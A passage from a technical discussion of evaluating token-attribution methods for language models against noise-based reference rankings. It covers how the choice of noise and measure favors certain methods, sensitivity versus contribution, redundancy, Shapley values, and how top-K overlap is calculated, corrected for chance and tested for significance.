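Signed scores need many more draws when the noise is small. For a token with a gradient length of 1, a trace of −20 and σ = 0.01, the true average change is −0.001. Single draws vary by about 0.01 because of the slope term, so an average over ten draws has a standard error of about 0.003, three times the size of the true change. A simple fix is to pair each noise vector with its exact opposite, so that the slope terms cancel within each pair.

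*Noiser* also keeps the sign but doesn't use such pairs. Its noise level, k_min, may be too high for the small-noise formulas to apply to the most sensitive token. For less sensitive tokens, the same noise may be weak, and their order could depend a lot on chance.

The other problem is that the noise reference may not distinguish between target words. A word's log-probability is its logit z_w minus a term shared by the whole vocabulary. If every logit were a linear function of the embedding, the noise would raise and lower z_w equally, and the average fall in log-probability would come entirely from the shared term. A token would then have the same signed score for "basketball", "football" and every other target, and that score would equal the mean KL divergence. Real logits are not linear, but weak noise mostly moves the embedding back and forth. Noise can therefore separate the words that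 support "basketball" from those that oppose it only if it is strong enough to hide what a word means.

### The choice of measure favors particular methods

Some attribution methods calculate these same slopes and curvatures directly, without noise. The clearest case is a family of methods called Jacobian Scopes. They use the Jacobian J_i, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in token i's embedding affect the final hidden vector y, from which the model computes its logits. Each Scope chooses a direction v in the space of final vectors and scores the token by ‖vᵀJ_i‖, the rate at which small changes to the embedding can move y in that direction.

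In Semantic Scope, v is the target word's row of the unembedding matrix, so the score equals the length of the gradient of the target's logit. Small noise also measures this length when the evaluator records squared or absolute changes in the logit. With weak enough noise and enough draws, Semantic Scope and this reference must therefore produce the same ranking. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a worst case because, to first order, a change of length ℓ can move the logit by at most ℓ‖g_i‖. A random change of the same length typically moves it 1/√d as much, which is 1/64 for an embedding with d = 4,096 entries. This factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

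Temperature Scope uses the direction of y, so it measures how easily a token changes the length of y, which controls how sharply the probabilities peak. A noise reference that recorded squared changes in that length would agree with Temperature Scope just as closely. Any choice of v defines both an attribution method and a noise reference on which that method gets a perfect score.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the next-token distribution most. The trace that governs mean KL divergence is a sum over all such directions:

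$$\mathrm{tr}(F_i)=\sum_{k}\lambda_k\,\lVert u_k^{\top}J_i\rVert^2$$

The u_k are perpendicular directions in the space of final vectors, and λ_k is the sensitivity of the distribution along each. Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction. On 1,000 story passages, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity, the top ten for about 65%, and the top 1,000 or so for nearly all of it. These shares describe the final vector before the Jacobian connects it to a particular token, so Fisher Scope may capture more or less than 37% of a given token's trace. Using up to 256 directions raised its deletion score only slightly on the model tested. A KL-based reference should therefore be biased toward Fisher Scope's ranking but not match it exactly.

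Noise is one way to estimate the full trace, and for short prompts it takes less computation than an exact calculation. The exact calculation takes one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, however long the prompt is. If the vector has 4,096 entries and each token gets ten noise draws, the noise reference needs more passes than the exact calculation for prompts longer than about 410 tokens.

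| What the evaluator records | What small noise measures | Related attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| Squared or absolute change in the target's logit | Length of the gradient | Semantic Scope (same ranking) |
| Squared change in the length of the final vector | Sensitivity of that length | Temperature Scope (same ranking) |
| KL divergence | Trace of the Fisher information | Fisher Scope (partial match) |
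| Signed change | Trace of the Hessian block | HETA's curvature term (loose relation) |

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

M_i is an attention-based weight that limits credit to tokens that can pass information to the target position. S_i measures curvature. I_i is the KL divergence after masking the token, which makes HETA partly a leave-one-out method. β and γ both default to 0.5.

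HETA's curvature term multiplies the token's Hessian block by random vectors r, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and averages the sum of the absolute entries of H_i r. This average differs from the trace. Suppose f curves upward along one entry of an embedding and downward along another, with second derivatives of 5 and −5. The trace is 0, so a signed noise reference gives the token a score of 0, but HETA's curvature term is 10. The HETA paper defines this term inconsistently. The main formula and the algorithm use only the token's own block, while an appendix sums second derivatives across all tokens, which would include interactions between them.

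HETA's experiments offer some evidence on how slope and curvature compare. One variant replaced the Hessian term with squared gradients, the quantity behind the mean squared change. On 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens, the deletion score fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and the running time from 455 to 240 seconds. Curvature thus seems to add information that the slope lacks. But the curvature term made a poor ranking on its own. With GPT-J, it scored 2.89 on soft comprehensiveness, against 9.78 for the full method. In a separate stability test, its scores also varied more than three times as much as the full method's under slight input noise. Neither result carries over directly to a noise reference, because the soft test depends partly on the size of the scores and HETA's term is not the trace. Both are still a reason for caution about rankings based on curvature alone, such as a signed reference with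 weak noise.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

The case for treating noise rankings as importance rankings is an intuition, stated in *Noiser*, that "tokens with higher importance are more sensitive to noise injection." This intuition can fail even in very simple models.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline such as zero. They illustrate this with a formula that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as one in the first. But if someone puts $1,000 into the first and $50 into the second, the first contributes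 $1,050 and the second only $500. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes much the same distinction between local and global attribution.

The same thing can happen with embeddings. Take a model with two tokens, each with a two-entry embedding, and an output of f = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂:

| | Weights w | Embedding e | Fall in f after zeroing | Typical change from noise |
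|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 3σ |
| Token 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | σ |

The output depends only on the first entry of each embedding, which has a weight of 3 for token 1 and 1 for token 2. Token 1's entry is zero, so it adds nothing to the output. Noise fills that entry with random values, and the weight of 3 amplifies them. The noise reference therefore ranks token 1 first, while zeroing ranks token 2 first, so their top-1 overlap is zero. More draws would not change this, and neither would stronger noise, since the ratio of the two tokens' noise effects is 3 to 1 at every σ. A signed reference would be no better, because both tokens have a true average of zero and chance would decide their order.

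Similarly, replacing "professionally" with "never" in the LeBron James prompt might change the answer completely, so the output could be very sensitive at that position even if "professionally" itself adds little.

However, the choice of zero as the baseline is also somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline is instead an average embedding, say (1, 1), token 1 contributes 3 × (0 − 1) = −3 and token 2 contributes 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. Token 1 now has the larger effect in absolute terms, as in the noise ranking. The finding that token 1 contributes nothing depends on using a zero vector, which may be an unusual input for a language model.

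Ancona and colleagues also show how the two kinds of attribution are related. Written for tokens, their formula for the effect of zeroing is:

$$f(x)-f(x_{e_i=0})=e_i\cdot\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha e_i)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient as the embedding grows from zero to its real value, with the other tokens fixed. A small-noise reference uses the gradient only at the real value and does not multiply it by the embedding.

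The deletion tests by Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the missing multiplication matters in a real language model. Semantic Scope scores a token by the length of its gradient, while their version of gradient × input first multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. Each method scored higher in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, often by very little. Sensitivity was also clearly informative. On story endings with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Semantic Scope scored 1.16, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for random choice. These results suggest that in practice the two rankings often identify similarly useful tokens, even though the toy model shows that they can be complete opposites.

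An evaluator can build the multiplication into the noise by scaling the noise with each entry of the embedding, an option Zhao and Aletras considered. In the toy model, such noise leaves token 1's zero entry at zero, so token 2 ranks first, as it does after zeroing. For small noise, however, the mean squared change equals σ² times the squared length of the entry-by-entry product of gradient and embedding. The reference therefore ranks tokens exactly as gradient × input does when it scores them by the length of that product. The type of noise, like the output-change measure, can determine in advance which method scores best.

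Unequal embedding lengths cause a related distortion. Suppose the model rescales every embedding to the same length before using it, so that the output depends only on the embedding's direction. Doubling an embedding's length would then leave the output unchanged but halve the gradient, and noise of a fixed σ would give the token half the score. Setting σ in proportion to each embedding's length removes this effect. It does nothing for the toy model, where both embeddings have a length of 2. Many language models rescale vectors inside each layer but also carry the original ones forward, so the right correction probably lies between a fixed σ and a proportional one.

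### Flat regions and redundant tokens

Weak noise has no effect where the output is flat, and the output can be flat because a token's effect has already reached its maximum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2, setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, but a small change in x would not affect it.

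Second derivatives don't help here, because they are also zero where the function is flat. Pramanik and colleagues argue for second derivatives using the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The gradient is zero there, as they say, but so is every second derivative. Strong noise does change the output, which rises from 0 to about 0.17 on average with σ = 2 on x₁ alone.

In a prompt, redundancy is a likely cause of flatness. Consider "LeBron James, the Lakers star, professionally plays the sport of". The name and the team both point to basketball, so a model might need only one of them. A simple function captures the problem:

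$$f=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)+0.1\,x_3,\qquad x_1=x_2=x_3=1$$

The output is 1.1. Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to bring the first part to its maximum of 1, so removing one of them or adding small noise to them doesn't change the output. Removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.1, and noise on x₃ changes it by about 0.1σ. Removal and noise therefore both rank x₃ first, even though x₁ and x₂ together account for 1.0 of the 1.1.

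Leave-one-out scores would agree perfectly with this noise reference on the top token. That agreement would be little evidence that the scores are right, because both methods disturb one token at a time and so miss effects that appear only when several tokens change together.

Ancona and colleagues show a visual version of this with an image classifier. They covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how the output changed. Only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. A likely reason is that neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so most of what a small patch shows is still available from the rest of the image when the patch is covered.

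One-at-a-time tests can also give too much credit. If f = x₁x₂ + 0.9x₃ and every input is 1, removing either x₁ or x₂ lowers the output by 1, while removing x₃ lowers it by 0.9, so x₃ ranks last. But x₁ and x₂ produce their 1.0 only together, so testing them separately counts it twice. If they split the credit, each gets 0.5 and x₃ ranks first.

### Remedies and what they cost

Stronger noise is the simplest remedy for redundancy, since it takes no extra passes. For the function with the minimum, the mean absolute changes are:

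| Noise level σ | x₁ or x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.160 |

The redundant inputs overtake x₃ at about σ = 1. This happens because noise pushes x₁ below zero, where it cancels part of x₂. Noise cannot be working by hiding x₁, since removing x₁ entirely still has no effect. In a language model, the equivalent would be an embedding that misleads the model about the sport. Such an embedding would be far from any real word, which is itself a reason to doubt the model's response.

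Since very strong noise acts much like deletion, raising σ moves the reference along a scale from gradient-based scores toward removal-based ones.

Another remedy is to disturb several tokens together. Removing both x₁ and x₂ reveals their joint effect of 1.0, but weak noise on both does not, because their sum stays close to 2, well above the level where the output starts to fall. More generally, for a smooth function, the second-order interaction between tokens i and j depends on the Hessian block H_ij that links them, and this term averages to zero if the two noise vectors are independent. Small independent noise on a group therefore gives approximately the sum of the separate scores.

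Joint tests also need many more passes as the text gets longer. The seven-token prompt has 21 pairs, or 210 passes at ten draws each. A 2,000-token document has almost two million pairs and would need about 20 million passes, and testing every pair would still miss a fact that the text mentions three times. Testing whole phrases or sentences takes fewer passes, but someone has to decide where the groups begin and end.

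Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average each token's contribution over every order in which the tokens can join the input, and they handle interactions without a list of groups. In the example, x₁ adds 1 when it joins before x₂ and nothing when it joins after, so x₁ and x₂ each get 0.5. With 0.1 for x₃, the values add up to the full 1.1, and the redundant tokens take the top two places.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which takes 128 passes for seven tokens and more than a billion for 30. Sampling 100 random orders of the seven-token prompt would take about 700 passes, roughly ten times as many as the fixed-scale noise reference, and the results would have sampling error. *TokenShapley* (2025), which applies Shapley values to individual tokens, notes that ContextCite works mainly with whole sentences. ContextCite fits a linear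 surrogate to the effects of removing text, and fitting one for single tokens takes a lot of computation.

Shapley values can also split credit among too many tokens for a top-K list to be useful. If a text mentioned the same fact 11 times and any one mention was enough, each would get 1/11, or about 0.09. The minor token x₃, with 0.1, would again rank first. Computing Shapley values also involves leaving tokens out, so the evaluator still has to choose how to represent a missing token.

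### Do single-token effects add up in practice?

The toy functions show that single-token effects need not add up to joint effects, but not how large the gap is in a real model. For a smooth function, Pramanik and colleagues bound the gap by a sum with one term for every pair of tokens. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the gap can grow quickly as more of the prompt changes.

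In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap while studying which tokens are worth keeping in the data for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example prompts and responses. For each response token, they estimated how much the model would improve on held-out examples if trained on that token. A prompt token's influence was the change in that estimate when they replaced the prompt token with another.

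For each of 200 math problems, they replaced prompt tokens one at a time, added up the separate influences, and compared the total with the influence of replacing the same tokens all at once. They drew the token groups at random, with three groups of each size in the tests that used a fixed number of tokens.

| Prompt tokens replaced together | Error | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top quarter |
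|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.906 | 0.795 | 0.820 |
| 32 | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.481 | 0.601 |
| 10% of the prompt | 0.392 | 0.741 | 0.645 | 0.720 |
| 50% | 0.617 | 0.531 | 0.490 | 0.606 |
| 90% | 0.711 | 0.458 | 0.432 | 0.550 |

The error ranges from 0, when the sums match the joint influences exactly, to 1. An error of 0.619 would result if one set of influences had the right signs but was about four times too large throughout. For the other three measures, 1 means perfect agreement, and chance would give an overlap of about 0.25.

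Adding up single-token effects therefore gets the size of joint effects badly wrong once many tokens change, but it preserves much of the order. Even with 90% of the prompt replaced, the overlap was more than twice the chance level. Agreement on the direction of the influence, weighted by its size, was higher still, falling from 0.952 with two tokens replaced to 0.770 with 90% replaced. Wu and colleagues conclude that single-token measurements remain useful for selecting tokens.

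That conclusion applies only loosely to a noise reference. The test replaced tokens instead of adding noise, and it measured influence on a training signal rather than on the probability of an output. The table also ranks response tokens by how strongly the change in the prompt affects them, so it does not show whether single-token tests would put the right prompt tokens in the top K. Random groups may even make the additive approach look more accurate than it is, because two tokens drawn at random from a math problem will rarely convey the same fact.

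An evaluator can test a particular reference for redundancy more directly by running the sufficiency test on its top K tokens, which takes one extra pass. For the function with the minimum, keeping only the top-ranked x₃ reduces the output from 1.1 to 0.1, even though the two removed inputs both had scores of zero.

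## How is top-K overlap calculated, and what counts as a high score?

Top-K overlap is the fraction of the method's top K tokens that are also in the reference's top K. No fixed value counts as high, because an overlap of 0.60 is unremarkable on a ten-token prompt but very unlikely to occur by chance on a 100-token one. An evaluator therefore has to compare the score with the overlap expected by chance, the overlap achieved by simple rules for picking tokens, and the overlap between the reference and a second one produced the same way.

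### From two rankings to one number

The invented noise reference for the LeBron James prompt has "LeBron", "James" and "sport" as its top 3. Suppose an attribution method ranks the seven tokens in the order "LeBron", "sport", "of", "James", "plays", "professionally", "the". If T_K stands for a top-K set, the overlap is:

$$o=\frac{|T_K^{\text{ref}}\cap T_K^{\text{method}}|}{K}$$

The two top 3s share "LeBron" and "sport", so o = 2/3, or 0.67.

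Many papers report the Jaccard index instead, also known as intersection over union. It divides the number of shared tokens by the number of different tokens in the two sets together:

$$J=\frac{|T_K^{\text{ref}}\cap T_K^{\text{method}}|}{|T_K^{\text{ref}}\cup T_K^{\text{method}}|}=\frac{o}{2-o}$$

Here the two sets together contain four different tokens, so J = 0.50. On a single prompt, each measure determines the other, but averages over several prompts can rank methods differently. For example, with K = 5 and two prompts, suppose method A gets all five tokens right on one prompt and none on the other, while method B gets three right on both. B has the higher mean overlap (0.60 against 0.50), but A has the higher mean Jaccard index (0.50 against 0.43), because the Jaccard index gives extra weight to near-perfect matches.

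Both measures ignore the scores themselves because different methods produce different kinds of number, such as LIME coefficients and Shapley values. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Twenty-one described the set of top features as the most critical information they relied on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

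### Measures that count order and sign

Most interviewees also cared about the order of the top features and the direction of their effects, so Krishna and colleagues defined three stricter versions of top-K overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared token only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its scores have the same sign in both lists, and signed-rank agreement requires both conditions. In the example, only "LeBron" has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33. If the method gave "sport" a negative score and the reference gave it a positive one, sign agreement would also be 0.33.

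Rank agreement gives no credit for a token that is even one position off. A method whose top 3 was "of", "LeBron", "James" would have an overlap of 0.67 but a rank agreement of zero, because putting "of" first moves "LeBron" and "James" down one position.

Spearman's correlation compares the full rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks, then:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

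Kendall's τ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, 18 pairs are in the same order and three are in opposite orders, so τ is 15/21, or 0.71, and Spearman's correlation is 0.82.

Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list. In a 1,000-token document, a method could rank the three most important tokens correctly, shuffle the other 997, and get an expected Spearman correlation of about 0.01. Conversely, if a method swapped the reference's top three tokens with the next three in a 100-token prompt, the correlation would be 0.9997 but the top-3 overlap would be zero. Top-K overlap is better suited to readers who look at only a few tokens, but top-3 overlap doesn't distinguish a method that ranks "James" fourth from one that ranks it last.

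Rank-biased overlap is a compromise. It averages the top-d overlap A_d over every depth d, with weights that shrink further down the list:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The setting p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights shrink. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) sets it to 1 − 1/n for n features, which would be 6/7 for the seven-token LeBron James prompt. From seventh place on, both lists contain every token, so A_d is 1.

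| Measure | Example | Average for a random ranking | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.43 | Order within the top 3, and everything below it |
| Jaccard at 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | The same |
| Rank agreement at 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 | Near misses |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.82 | 0 | Whether differences are near the top or the bottom |
| Kendall's τ | 0.71 | 0 | The same |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.88 | 0.66 | Very little, but it depends on p |

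The same two rankings can score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.88, depending on how overlap is calculated. Rank-biased overlap gives the highest score, but a random ranking would average 0.66 on it, because two full rankings of the same seven tokens always overlap completely when K reaches seven.

### Correcting for chance

A random ranking puts each token in its top K with probability K/n, so its expected overlap with the reference is also K/n. For three tokens out of seven, this chance level is 0.43. The corrected score measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the method covers:

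$$o_{\text{adj}}=\frac{o-K/n}{1-K/n}$$

The correction lowers the example's score from 0.67 to 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, recommend it for attribution methods applied to models that read DNA. It has the same form as the adjusted Rand index, a measure from cluster analysis.

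The Jaccard index needs its own chance level. Its average over all possible random top 3s is 0.30, whereas converting the chance overlap of 0.43 with the formula o/(2 − o) gives 0.27. In the example, the corrected Jaccard index is 0.28 and the corrected overlap is 0.42, so corrected scores are not comparable between papers that use different measures.

A corrected score gives the size of the agreement, but not how easily luck could produce it. For that, we need the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that a random top K shares exactly s tokens with the reference:

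$$P(s)=\frac{\binom{K}{s}\binom{n-K}{K-s}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

There are 35 ways to choose three tokens from seven, and 13 of them include at least two of the reference's top 3. A random ranking would therefore do at least as well as the example method 37% of the time, so one short prompt is very weak evidence.

The length of the prompt makes a big difference. Suppose a method gets three of the top five tokens right:

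| Prompt length | Overlap | Chance level | Corrected score | Probability of three or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.0006 |

When K is more than half of n, some overlap is unavoidable. Krishna and colleagues used K = 5 on COMPAS, a criminal-defendant dataset with only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so the overlap can't fall below 0.60. On this dataset, overlap and the share of feature pairs in the same order tended to be somewhat higher than the other agreement measures. Chance alone would produce a gap like that, since random rankings average 0.71 on overlap and 0.50 on pair order, but only 0.14 on rank agreement.

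Correcting for chance matters less when the chance level is low. Han and Kim measured how well attributions recovered the DNA patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to. Chance levels varied 3.6-fold across 268 of these proteins. A published classification had divided five of them into successes, a partial failure and complete failures, and Han and Kim report that correction overturns it. But in their own models, the protein classed as a partial failure already had the second-highest raw score (0.502, against 0.339 for one classed as a success). Subtracting chance barely changed the order, because every chance level was below 0.07. It did show that the two lowest scores, 0.013 and 0.009, were below chance.

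Han and Kim advise against reading such slightly negative corrected scores as a sign that the method systematically picks the wrong tokens. The same caution applies to short prompts. In the LeBron James prompt, a method whose top 3 shared only one token with the reference's top 3 would have a corrected score of −0.17, but a random ranking would score that low or lower 63% of the time.

### Simple rules as baselines

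The chance level K/n assumes that an uninformative method is equally likely to pick any token. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which concerns models that read heart ultrasounds, shows why this assumption can be wrong. The processing that turns a model's internal values into an attribution map leaves its own patterns, even if the map has no information about the particular input. The paper therefore recommends measuring chance by putting a random map through the same processing.

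In text, evaluators sometimes score a word by adding up the scores of its pieces. If those scores are positive, words with more pieces tend to get higher totals, even when the scores are random. When the reference also uses sums, both top-K lists tend to include the same many-piece words, so the overlap expected by chance is higher than K/n. Evaluators can measure this chance level by giving every token a random score and running the rest of the evaluation as usual.

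Top-K overlap can also be high because important tokens tend to occur in certain positions. When Han and Kim accounted for where the DNA patterns usually occur, chance levels rose to between 1.6 and 2.0 times the uniform ones. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) found a similar positional pattern in language models. The words with the highest attribution for next-word predictions clustered at the end of the context, with a smaller cluster at the beginning.

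A rule that always picks the K most recent tokens might therefore beat K/n without using any information about the model. On the LeBron James prompt, it would pick "the", "sport" and "of" and get an overlap of 0.33. Picking the first three tokens instead gives "LeBron", "James" and "professionally", with an overlap of 0.67, the same as the example method. If all the prompts in a dataset begin with a name, an attribution method should have to beat the rule that picks the first K tokens.

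*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares each method with random scores on the same images, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which handles paired results and doesn't assume a normal distribution. It also suggests an edge detector as an alternative baseline. For text, picking the rarest words would be a similar baseline, because it uses the input but not the model.

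### Choosing K

The example method's score depends heavily on K:

| K | Overlap | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Someone who chose K after seeing these results could present the method as either mediocre or perfect. Fixing K in advance or reporting the whole curve of overlap against K is safer.

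A fixed K is the most common choice. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier papers that used K values of 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 11. A small K makes sense when the evaluator expects only one or two decisive words. But in general, a K that is too small leaves out important tokens, and one that is too large adds unimportant tokens and raises the overlap. With a fixed K, the overlap expected by chance also varies with prompt length. For K = 5, it is 0.50 for ten tokens and 0.05 for 100.

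Setting K to a percentage of the prompt's tokens, such as 10%, keeps the overlap expected by chance roughly constant across prompt lengths. But it assumes that the number of important tokens grows in proportion to prompt length. This seems doubtful for factual questions, where a long document may contain only one sentence that matters.

K can also depend on the scores. Proietti and colleagues take the smallest set of words whose scores add up to at least a chosen share of the total. In the LeBron James reference, "LeBron" and "James" account for 61% of the total score of 5.7, and adding "sport" brings the share to 81%, so a 60% threshold gives K = 2 and an 80% threshold gives K = 3. This method requires non-negative scores. It can also work badly for long documents with an absolute noise reference, because hundreds of unimportant tokens each have a small positive score from random variation,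 and together these scores may make up much of the total.

Kamp and colleagues instead count a token as important if it is a peak, meaning that its score is higher than those of both neighbors and above the average for the text. The reference scores for the LeBron James prompt average 0.81, so "LeBron" (2.1) and "sport" (1.1) are peaks. "Plays" (0.5) beats its neighbors but is below average. "James" has the second-highest score in the prompt but is not a peak because its neighbor "LeBron" scores higher. The rule therefore counts the name only once, which is reasonable for display but a drawback if the aim is to find every influential token.

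In tests on pairs of sentences averaging 21 tokens in total, the rule picked an average of 4.5 tokens for a variant of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators marked about four. Compared with a fixed K of 4, it raised the summed agreement scores by 0.02 for gradient × input and by 0.01 for integrated gradients, but it did not improve on fixed values above 5. Longer lists match more often by chance, which may explain part of these small gains.

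The scores in that experiment also need careful interpretation because of how the measure, agreement@k, is calculated. It takes every token that at least one method selects and averages the share of methods that select it. For two methods with the same K, the score is 1/(2 − o), where o is the fraction of the K tokens that both lists share, so it is 0.50 even when the lists have nothing in common.

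When two lists have different lengths, there is no single K to divide the overlap by, so the Jaccard index is the natural replacement. Two random lists of lengths K₁ and K₂ drawn from the same n tokens share K₁K₂/n tokens on average.

Evaluators can also compare phrases instead of tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that methods often select different tokens from the same phrase. In one 13-token example, 12 of the tokens appeared in at least one method's top 4, although most methods had selected something from the same two verb phrases. Some gradient-based methods also tended to select punctuation, which made up roughly 10% of their top 4s. Comparing phrases reduces the effect of such differences, but it also raises the chance level, because a text has fewer phrases than tokens (15.3 against 24.4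 on average in their data). The correction for chance therefore has to use the number of phrases as n.

### Ties and negative scores

Ties matter when they cross the top-K cutoff. They are common when people or language models assign scores directly. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to rate the importance of each word in a question. In one example about how many peaches Steven has, "peaches" gets 60% and "Jake" and "Steven" get 20% each, so the top 2 could include either name.

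Software often breaks ties by position, putting the earlier token first. On the LeBron James prompt, a method that scored every token zero would then look as good as the example method, because its top 3 would be "LeBron", "James" and "professionally". Kamp and colleagues broke ties in their human scores at random, which removes this bias but makes the result vary from run to run. Splitting the credit among tied tokens avoids both problems. If t tokens are tied for the s remaining places, each counts as s/t of a token. All seven tokens of the all-zero method then count as 3/7, and its overlap is 0.43, the chance level.

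Spearman's correlation usually handles ties by averaging the tied ranks, but this doesn't help with top-K overlap because it doesn't determine which of the tied tokens belong in the set.

When some scores are negative, tokens can be ranked by value or by absolute value, and the choice can change the overlap. Krishna and colleagues rank by absolute value, while Wu and colleagues rank by value when choosing tokens to keep for training. Suppose a method gives "LeBron" 2.0, "professionally" −1.5, "sport" 1.2 and "James" 1.0, with the rest near zero, and the reference's top 3 tokens are "LeBron", "sport" and "James". Ranking by value gives an overlap of 1.0, but ranking by absolute value puts "professionally" in the top 3 instead of "James" and lowers the overlap to 0.67.

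Ignoring the signs of the scores can also change correlations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two sets of scores with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The Spearman correlation is calculated from ranks by absolute value, which ignore the signs.

### How far the reference agrees with itself

A noise-based reference ranking depends on random draws, so rebuilding it with new draws might change the top K. An evaluator with 20 draws per token can estimate this variation by building one ranking from ten of them and another from the other ten, then computing the top-K overlap between the two, called the reliability ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.80, a method that scores 0.78 may be about as good as can be measured with this reference.

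For the LeBron James prompt, we can estimate the ceiling using the standard deviation of 0.5 across draws that we assumed earlier. With ten draws, two copies would almost always have the same top 3. At K = 4, the boundary lies between "plays" (0.5) and "of" (0.3). Each copy ranks "plays" above "of" with a probability of 0.81, so two copies have the same fourth token about 70% of the time. If no other tokens change places, the ceiling is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.92.

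A method can score above the ceiling. One that reproduced the ranking from an unlimited number of draws would always put "plays" ahead of "of" and match a single copy 81% of the time, for an average overlap of 0.95. It would score higher because only one of the two rankings would have random error. A reference built from all 20 draws would also be more reliable than either half.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) measured the stability of SHAP by running it several times on the same text and taking the median Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. The results varied less when they scored whole sentences instead of tokens. An unstable method also limits the overlap, so an evaluator should measure the stability of both the method and the reference ranking.

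The overlap between references built with different noise scales or output-change measures shows how much the top K depends on those settings, which repeated draws under the same settings don't show.

### When the top K cannot change

A simple condition shows when errors in the scores are too small to matter. Let rᵢ be token i's true noise score, meaning its average over unlimited draws, and r̂ᵢ its estimate. Sort the estimates from highest to lowest. The estimated top K is correct if:

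$$\hat r_{(K)}-\hat r_{(K+1)}>2\max_i|\hat r_i-r_i|$$

The left side is the gap between the estimated scores of the last token inside the top K and the first one outside it. In the worst case, the estimate for the token inside is too high by the largest error and the estimate for the token outside is too low by the same amount, so if the gap is more than twice that error, the token inside still has the higher true score. Changes of order within the top K don't affect the overlap.

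For the LeBron James reference, the gap is 0.6 at K = 3, so the top 3 contains the right tokens as long as every error is below 0.3. At K = 4, every error would have to be below 0.1, which is less than one standard error.

The condition is stricter than necessary. With ten draws, all seven errors are below 0.3 only about two-thirds of the time, yet the estimated top 3 is correct more than 99% of the time. Most large errors affect tokens far from the boundary or move a token away from it. Wu and colleagues derive an exact condition for their own problem, in which a prompt token's score depends on which response tokens are kept in the training data. They can do this because they know how each removal affects each score. The effect of random noise on each score isn't known in this way, so a statistical test is more useful here.

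Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test a top-K set by comparing every feature in it with every feature outside it. The set passes only if all the comparisons are statistically significant. The test accounts for the fact that the top K was chosen using the same scores it examines. For the LeBron James reference, the weakest comparison at K = 3 is "sport" against "plays", with a p-value of 0.007, so the top 3 passes at the usual 0.05 level. At K = 4, "plays" against "of" has a p-value of 0.37, so the top 4 fails.

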